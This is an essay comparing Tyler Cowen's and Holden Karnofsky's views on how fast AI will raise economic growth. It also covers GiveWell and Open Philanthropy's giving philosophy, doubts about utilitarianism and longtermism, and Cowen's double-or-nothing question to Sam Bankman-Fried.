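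Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, and AI can speed up 80 of them but not the 20 spent on safety trials and inspections. If AI does its part ten times faster, the total falls to 28 hours and output per hour rises 3.6-fold. If AI does it a thousand times faster, the total is just over 20 hours and output per hour rises almost fivefold. While those 20 hours remain, output per hour cannot rise more than fivefold, however capable the AI is.

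The ceiling limits how far output can rise but does little to limit how fast it gets there. A fivefold rise over 30 years requires growth of 5.5% a year, and over ten years about 17%. Cowen told Patel that he expected an extra half a percentage point of growth a year, which would leave the economy only about 16% larger after 30 years than without it. In the example, AI would have to save just 14 of the 100 hours to achieve that. His low figure therefore depends mainly on institutions being slow to use AI, and much less on work AI could never do.

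Patel objected that AI would supply workers as well as ideas, so every barbershop could have a thousand times the staff. In the example, AI would then do the last 20 hours too. Cowen answered with further obstacles: energy, regulation, clinical trials and, above all, people who do not want their world to change. He pointed out that much of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to provide it is not scarce.

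Patel then asked what Cowen would say to a farmer in 2000 BC who cited bottlenecks to dismiss the growth that would follow the industrial revolution. Cowen said he and the farmer would agree that it was going to take a long time, and shake hands. Cowen does not think bottlenecks last for ever, though the example is a good answer to anyone who does. The growth took more than 3,500 years to arrive, and Cowen added that it was only about 1.5% a year during the industrial revolution itself. Patel reminded him that China has grown at 10% a year for decades, but China started from an income of around $200 a head and could copy what richer countries had already done.

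They also disagreed about whether more minds produce faster growth, and Karnofsky's whole explanation of past acceleration depends on that. Cowen was not sure that doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate. In Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), he had observed that the development of Korea, China and India brought vast numbers of new researchers into the world economy, yet America grew faster in the 1960s than it has recently. This counts against a simple version of Karnofsky's loop, but less so if ideas get harder to find, because the added researchers may then have kept growth from falling. AI could still overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas if the number of artificial researchers grew fast enough.

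### Questioning an AI company

Cowen raised these doubts with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), recorded at the company that March. He asked less about the models' abilities than about who would let them be used. He asked whether the government would have to hire more people before it could replace half the staff of its housing department with AI. Clark thought the replacement could work only once AI was powerful enough to help plan it, and that politics might still prevent it. Cowen also asked whether laws protecting half of today's jobs might be the best realistic outcome, since people would accept AI more readily if life still looked familiar. Clark doubted that protected work would feel meaningful.

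Clark and Cowen were surprisingly close on growth. Clark expected American growth of 3% to 5% a year in ten years' time. Cowen said he heard 20% and 30% "all the time" and found such figures absurd. He repeated his half-point estimate and gave 5% as his upper bound. Much like Cowen, Clark argued that the fast-growing part of the economy is small and that AI developers underestimate the physical world. He had just read of robot hands that succeeded 60% of the time, which he considered too unreliable to trust with holding a baby. Cowen then asked him to argue that AI would have no effect on growth. Clark could imagine heavy regulation or a war over Taiwan preventing any effect, but he put the chance of no effect below 1%. He also admitted that he had consistently underestimated AI and might be doing so again.

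### Cowen in 2026 and the evidence on growth

Cowen's estimate of how much AI will raise annual growth has hardly changed. It was a quarter to half a percentage point in August 2023, and in a keynote on 21 May 2026, described in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he still expected growth to rise from about 2% to 2.5%. He called AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025), he conceded that the half point is "very much a guess", based partly on how rarely American growth strays far from 2%. He told Sana that human adoption, rather than the quality of the models, limits growth, so better models give him no reason to revise his estimate. He said he would revise it if inefficient institutions rushed to build AI into their work, which he thought possible but highly unlikely.

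He also offered Sana a precedent, saying that better software and inventory management raised American productivity growth by about half a percentage point between 1995 and 1998. The Bennett School's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) puts the effect of broadband on economic growth in the late 1990s at about one percentage point. The two figures measure different things, but a reader who prefers the larger one could double Cowen's estimate and still be using his method.

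Cowen expects AI to have large effects in the long run. He thinks it will help to cure "basically everything that kills people" within about 40 years, after millions of people have found work running experiments to test its ideas. He prefers to compare AI to electricity, which took 40 years to spread, though he expects AI to spread faster. He also thinks growth figures will leave out much of the benefit, because a new cure has no earlier price to compare with. Karnofsky had made a similar point about growth statistics when he answered Barnett in Cold Takes. By 2026, then, Cowen accepted something close to transformative AI this century and disputed mainly its speed. In an August column, he answered "Not much" when asked what could stop AI's advance.

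American productivity statistics so far look ordinary. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that productivity grew by about 1.9% in 2025, just under its long-run average of 2%. The economist Jason Furman attributed roughly 90% of economic growth in the first half of that year to spending on data centres and related capital, which reflects building AI more than using it. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) puts productivity growth during the computer boom at roughly 3% a year.

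Low adoption is only part of the explanation. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) summarises survey research finding that American workers are more likely to use generative AI than workers in other countries, and that American users spend more of their working time on it. Cowen suspects that many of them finish a four-hour memo in ten minutes and take the remaining time as leisure. If he is right, AI is already making people better off in a way the figures cannot capture.

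These numbers fit Cowen's view, but they are only weak evidence against Karnofsky's, because he expects a surge only once AI can do most research. Anton Korinek, an economist now at Anthropic, thinks that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years (Cole 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). We can't judge whether he is right from the lack of a surge in the 2025 statistics.

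Most economists who have modelled the question expect a slower change, though they disagree widely. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI makes output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become visible after 2100. That adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year to growth by 2040, a smaller boost than Cowen expects. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest 4% to 5% a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They agree that standard theory permits an explosion, but only under five conditions: automation is fast and covers the whole economy, people keep spending on what it produces, firms find buyers and invest, cyber attacks do not destroy the gains, and AI automates research. They think it very unlikely that all five will hold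 soon, and have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

Compounding shows how far apart these views are:

| Growth a year | Where the figure comes from | Economy after 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Recent American trend | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 2.5% | Cowen | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 4.7% | Within Moll and Imas's baseline | 2 times | 4 times |
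| 15.4% | Anthropic's "extreme" scenario | 8.6 times | 73 times |
| 30% | Open Philanthropy's threshold for explosive growth | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Past computing is the best evidence that the lower rows are wrong. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports Jones's figure that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. American growth stayed near 2% over that period. But those computers still needed people to decide what to calculate, and AI may take over that task. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the Chinese translation of a journal article, Jones himself allows for growth above 5% if AI eventually automates nearly every such weak link. He finished the article before taking leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic.

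The risks of AI could arrive quickly even if growth is slow. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its risks forward. An economy needs nearly all its links to improve before growth takes off, whereas an attacker needs to break only one, for example by using AI to hack the financial system. Cowen's bottlenecks are a serious argument against 30% growth, but they offer much less protection against the kind of accident or attack Aschenbrenner had in mind.

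## Ethical arguments and the experience of GiveWell

People who agree about when AI will arrive can still disagree about how much to do about it, because that also depends on how much the distant future matters. Karnofsky and Cowen have explained their moral views in separate interviews. Karnofsky developed his over more than a decade of deciding where to give away money, and Cowen developed his in a book about economic growth that he worked on for about 20 years.

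### What GiveWell could measure

In 2006 Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, a colleague at a hedge fund, wanted to know which charity would help the most people with their donations. Charity ratings at the time relied on the overhead ratio, the share of a budget spent on administration. American charities must report it to the tax authorities, so it was easy to compare. Karnofsky told Ezra Klein of The New York Times in 2021 that the ratio didn't seem very relevant, since a charity that pays for better staff or computers may help far more people even as its overhead rises.

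The two men founded GiveWell to find charities with proven methods, low costs relative to the good they did, and room to use more money. The Against Malaria Foundation was the first to meet all three criteria. It distributes insecticide-treated bed nets, which cost about $5, often cover two people and last several years. Randomised trials had shown that nets work, and the charity documented its deliveries and later surveyed people to see whether they still used them. In 2021 GiveWell estimated that averting one death cost $3,000 to $5,000. A donation of $4,000 therefore buys about 800 nets and averts roughly one death, so donors can't identify the person they saved. The effect can be detected only by comparing large groups with and without nets.

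For most charities, GiveWell couldn't produce such a figure. Often it could say only that the evidence was weak, or that a programme cost thousands of dollars per person and could not compete with nets. Klein objected that this was like searching for lost keys only under the lamppost, since nobody can run a randomised trial on preventing a war. Karnofsky replied that a large lit area is a sensible place to start. He also argued that the less we know about a project, the more we should expect it to be about average. By that reasoning, a well-measured project with excellent results can be a better bet than a poorly measured one that promises more, which also counts against much of what he later funded.

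### Risky grants and separate budgets

Open Philanthropy had billions of dollars to give away and had to convince only one couple. In Wiblin and Harris (2018), *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, Karnofsky says that in some ways Open Philanthropy and GiveWell have opposite philosophies. He called Open Philanthropy's approach hits-based giving and compared it to venture capital, in which nine out of ten investments might fail miserably as long as the tenth succeeds enough to make up for them. If each grant has a 10% chance of a hit and the grants are independent, ten grants have a 65% chance of producing at least one hit, and fifty have more than a 99% chance.

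He based this on the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on Mexican crop yields that led to the Green Revolution, which is widely credited with saving a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, a feminist philanthropist, funded the work behind the contraceptive pill, starting with a cheque for $40,000. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had read a cherry-picked set of successes, and told Klein that he would probably not have guessed how important the Mexican research would be. These cases prove that hits happen, but a funder can't use them to estimate how often. Open Philanthropy asked its staff to attach probabilities to their predictions about each grant and to write down the best case against it. This is a good way to catch overconfidence, though the results of the largest grants may not be known for decades. By 2021 Karnofsky had found it "surprisingly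 hard" to beat GiveWell's top charities.

Choosing between causes raised a harder problem. Some people think chickens hardly matter morally, and others, as Karnofsky (2016) noted in *Worldview Diversification*, think they matter at least 1% to 10% as much as humans. He estimated that campaigns against cages freed several chickens for life per dollar. At five per dollar, the $4,000 that averts one death from malaria would free 20,000 chickens. If a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human, that is like improving 200 human lives, but if it counts for a millionth as much, it is like improving a fiftieth of one life. Leaving a cage is not the same benefit as surviving malaria, but the value of freeing the chickens still varies ten-thousandfold between those two weights. Nobody knows the right weight, yet a donor who picks one and maximises will give either everything or nothing to chickens.

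Worldview diversification avoids that choice by dividing the money into separate budgets. One follows the assumptions of animal advocates, another is for helping only people alive today, and others are for improving the very long-run future. A tenth of Open Philanthropy's spending could make it the world's largest funder of farm animal welfare, so it could do a great deal for a neglected cause without committing all its money to it. The foundation diversified because it was uncertain which worldview is right. Karnofsky wrote in the same essay that it aimed to be neutral about risk, so it was not seeking steadier returns, as investors do when they diversify.

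No formula sets the size of each budget, so somebody still has to decide it. In 2018 the foundation expected to give longtermist budgets at least half of its available capital. Karnofsky said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he decides using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament. He imagines his conflicting moral views as friends who have to strike a deal, and looks for actions that one of them thinks are excellent and the others think are not too bad. This is a sensible guard against fanaticism, but two people could follow it honestly and divide the same money very differently.

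### Karnofsky's doubts about utilitarianism

Trying to do the most good per dollar can easily lead to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. In a July 2023 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris 2023), Karnofsky says he has moved significantly towards the strict version of this view but is less than half persuaded. He accepts the narrower rule that, between two similar ways of helping, he should choose the one that helps more people and helps them more. He doubts that providing malaria nets, helping hens and giving future people the chance to exist should all be measured on one scale.

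He takes the opposing case seriously. Common-sense morality has a terrible record, whereas Jeremy Bentham, the first utilitarian, was early to support women's rights and oppose slavery. Building ethics on a few simple principles might therefore help us avoid mistakes our descendants would find monstrous. The economist John Harsanyi also proved that a form of utilitarianism follows from giving people the gambles they would choose for themselves, along with some other assumptions. But once all benefits are on one scale, enough small ones outweigh anything else. If we expect 10⁵⁰ people to live in the future, every decision depends on what is best for them.

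Karnofsky doubts that even committed utilitarians believe this. He imagines an asteroid about to destroy Cleveland, which you could stop for 35 cents. In his example, nobody would blame you for refusing, and losing the city would not change the long-run future. A strict utilitarian who thinks donations can protect those 10⁵⁰ people should let the asteroid hit and donate the 35 cents, but hardly anyone would do that.

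He also objects on mathematical grounds to the principle that identical people count equally wherever they are. If there is any chance that the universe is infinite, a donation may help and harm infinitely many people. We could list them as one person helped, then a thousand harmed, repeating forever, or list the same people as a thousand helped, then one harmed. Neither order is the correct one, so there is no definite total. We can get one only if people further down the list count for less, with weights such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 that add up to a finite number. But then two identical people count differently, so the theory is no longer impartial.

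This is a serious difficulty for a theory meant to cover every possible case, but it gives much less reason to favour neighbours over strangers when both groups are finite, as they are in every decision GiveWell makes. Wiblin pointed out that nobody knows why induction works either, yet we still rely on it. Karnofsky answered that nobody has a better idea than induction, whereas ethics has an obvious alternative, which is to try to be a good person without a system, as most people do.

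### Whether the case for AI needs longtermism

Karnofsky's doubts are compatible with his concern about AI because he prefers to start from the forecast, whereas many effective altruists reached that concern by counting future generations. He told Klein in 2021 that if AI could transform the world this century, "the timescales have collapsed", and a funder need only think about the next few decades. By 2023 he said that people should care a lot about AI whatever their philosophy, and that the number of future people was an interesting but less important argument.

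A rough calculation supports him. If averting a death costs $4,000, a billion dollars spent on bed nets would avert 250,000 deaths, provided the charities could use that much money equally well. A billion dollars spent on AI safety would avert as many deaths in expectation if it lowered the chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive today by one in 32,000. Longtermism would make the case far stronger, but someone who cares only about living people can accept it, provided that AI arrives in their lifetimes and the money really reduces the risk.

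The second condition is the weak point, and GiveWell's experience shows why. No trial can detect a drop of one in 32,000 in the probability of an event that has never happened. Karnofsky told Wiblin that this work has poor feedback and often feels like paying people who think like him.

His 2022 comparison of AI with nuclear war relies more on longtermism, because its factor of ten applied only to effects on the very distant future. Someone who cares only about people alive now would drop that factor and ask how many of them each danger might kill.

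### Cowen's case for growth

Cowen set out his own ethics in *Stubborn Attachments*, published in October 2018. His main conclusion is that a society should maximise its rate of sustainable economic growth, within limits set by human rights. He defended the book at length in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018).

The argument begins with discounting. Firms rightly value a dollar 30 years from now below a dollar today, but Cowen thinks it wrong to treat well-being the same way. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death today would outweigh 39 billion deaths 500 years from now. He also imagines astronauts who travel near the speed of light and return in the far future, having aged very little. It would be absurd to care less about their safety because they were going faster. So he puts the discount rate on well-being at or near zero.

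Small differences in growth matter a great deal if we don't discount the future. After a century, an economy that grows at 2% a year is 2.7 times as large as one that grows at 1%, and after two centuries it is about seven times as large. Cowen thinks this also eases an old problem in economics. Nearly every policy makes some people worse off, and economists have no agreed way to weigh their losses against other people's gains. He thinks a society that is several times richer than another is plainly better, even if we can't rank societies that are closer in wealth.

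Cowen treats rights as near-absolute limits on the pursuit of growth. He would not torture and kill babies to raise the growth rate, and he condemned China's mass detention camps in Xinjiang even if officials believed they would bring stability. He said the violation is certain, while its supposed benefits are like a lottery ticket. Wiblin replied that respecting rights has equally uncertain long-run effects, so uncertainty alone is no reason to favour either side. Cowen conceded that consequences could not settle the question and that the book says little about how far rights extend. This is a large gap, because the rest of his theory depends on consequences.

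Cowen agrees with longtermists on a good deal. He doesn't discount future lives, he endorses most of what effective altruists have written about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential), and he called nuclear weapons "always the number one issue". Early drafts of the book had much more on such risks, but he cut that material because other authors had covered it. But he thinks ordinary people can do more about growth than about these risks. Most can work harder, save or start something new, whereas someone who resolves to prevent nuclear war may have no idea what to do next. Wiblin countered that people already have strong financial reasons to produce growth, so an altruist may achieve more elsewhere. Cowen himself used this argument from neglect about nuclear weapons in 2022.

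He also told Wiblin that humanity cannot "just slam the brakes on the car", an early version of his later advice on AI. In 2018 he thought that breakthroughs including AI might bring "a big period of explosive growth" before another slowdown. He gave no figure, so it isn't clear how much this differs from the half a percentage point he now predicts.

### How long civilisation will last

Cowen disagrees with many longtermists about how large humanity's future will be. He told Wiblin that the most likely outcome was about ten billion people living on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. He expected humanity never to leave the galaxy, and perhaps not the solar system. He argued that because wars keep recurring and weapons become more powerful, the worst will happen sooner or later.

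He put the chance of a collapse into violent poverty within a thousand years at 10% or more. At a steady 10% per thousand years, civilisation would last about 9,500 years on average, close to the 10,000 he gave as an example, and would have about a 0.5% chance of lasting 50,000. A population of ten billion, each living 70 years, would add up to about 1.4 trillion lives over 10,000 years, or nearly 180 for every person alive now. That is enough to make growth important, but it is so far below 10⁵⁰ that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would no longer outweigh everything else.

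Pessimism alone isn't enough to reach this result because, as Wiblin observed, even a 10% chance of a vast future would dominate the calculation, and so would a far smaller one. Cowen agreed, but said that if the chance is only 1%, the argument in his own book may be a new version of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a slight chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. He thinks such arguments are problematic but not always wrong, and he did not say when they are wrong. Elsewhere in the interview he was happy to multiply a 63% chance of progress by its value, so a longtermist can fairly ask at what probability he would stop doing this.

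Cowen kept questioning effective altruists about such limits. In August 2022 he asked MacAskill about the limits of expected value (the average outcome, weighted by probability) and whether he would side with aliens over humans. The second question tests impartiality, because if the aliens were happier than we are, adding up well-being might require us to give them the planet. In a talk at St Andrews that December, Cowen praised the movement but questioned how far to push its impartial reasoning. In 2023 he and the philosopher Peter Singer, who inspired much of the movement, discussed whether utilitarianism works only at the margin, for small changes to the world as it is. That idea fits Cowen's 2018 advice to keep most of common-sense morality and improve on it gradually.

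### Double or nothing

Cowen put his best-known question on the subject to Sam Bankman-Fried in March 2022. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided that the new Earth was a genuine addition. Cowen asked whether continuing to play would "St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence", a reference to an old puzzle about a game that has an infinite average payout but nearly always pays little. Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to an enormously valuable existence instead.

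Each round multiplies the expected number of worlds by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02. After ten rounds the expected number is about 1.22, so on average the game is worth playing. But the chance of winning all ten rounds and ending with 1,024 worlds is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840, and any loss leaves nothing. Someone who maximises expected value never has a reason to stop, because the next round always adds 2% to the expected number.

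A utilitarian can accept this and say that our intuitions fail with such large numbers. Another reply is that nobody knows such odds exactly. If the true chance of winning were 49%, the expected value after ten rounds would be 0.82 worlds, so a cautious utilitarian would refuse any real offer of this kind. This is good practical advice, but it doesn't answer the question, which stipulates the odds. A utilitarian could also give up neutrality about risk. If value rises with the square root of the number of worlds, two worlds are worth 1.41 times as much as one, and a 51% chance of two is worth only 0.72 times as much as one. The drawback is that such a person will sometimes choose less expected well-being to be safe.

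Maximising expected value works well for many small, independent bets, because the results average out. A gambler offered the odds in Cowen's game who wanted the fastest long-run growth would stake only 2% of his money each time. The game requires him to stake everything, so a single loss ends it. In hits-based giving, most grants fail, but each failure loses only that grant's budget, and the foundation can make another. Karnofsky's moral parliament would presumably reject the game too, because most of its members would consider the likely result a catastrophe.

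FTX collapsed that November, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. We can't infer from his answer to a thought experiment why he committed it. Cowen wrote on his blog that hardly anyone connected with the Future Fund, FTX's charitable arm, had foreseen the existential risk to the fund itself, so he was sceptical of their ability to predict such risks in systems far more complex and distant. This is a fair warning against overconfidence, though a hidden fraud is a different kind of danger from a danger that researchers can study openly. The fund's failure is also little evidence about forecasters outside it, including Karnofsky's staff.

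Two months before FTX collapsed, Karnofsky had published his own warning in Karnofsky (2022), *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. He argued that maximising is dangerous unless you are sure you are maximising the right thing, and that effective altruism constantly tempts people to maximise. At the time he thought its members' good judgment and moderation mostly kept them out of trouble. After the collapse, he wrote that he would now be less reassuring on that point and was not sure what to do about it.
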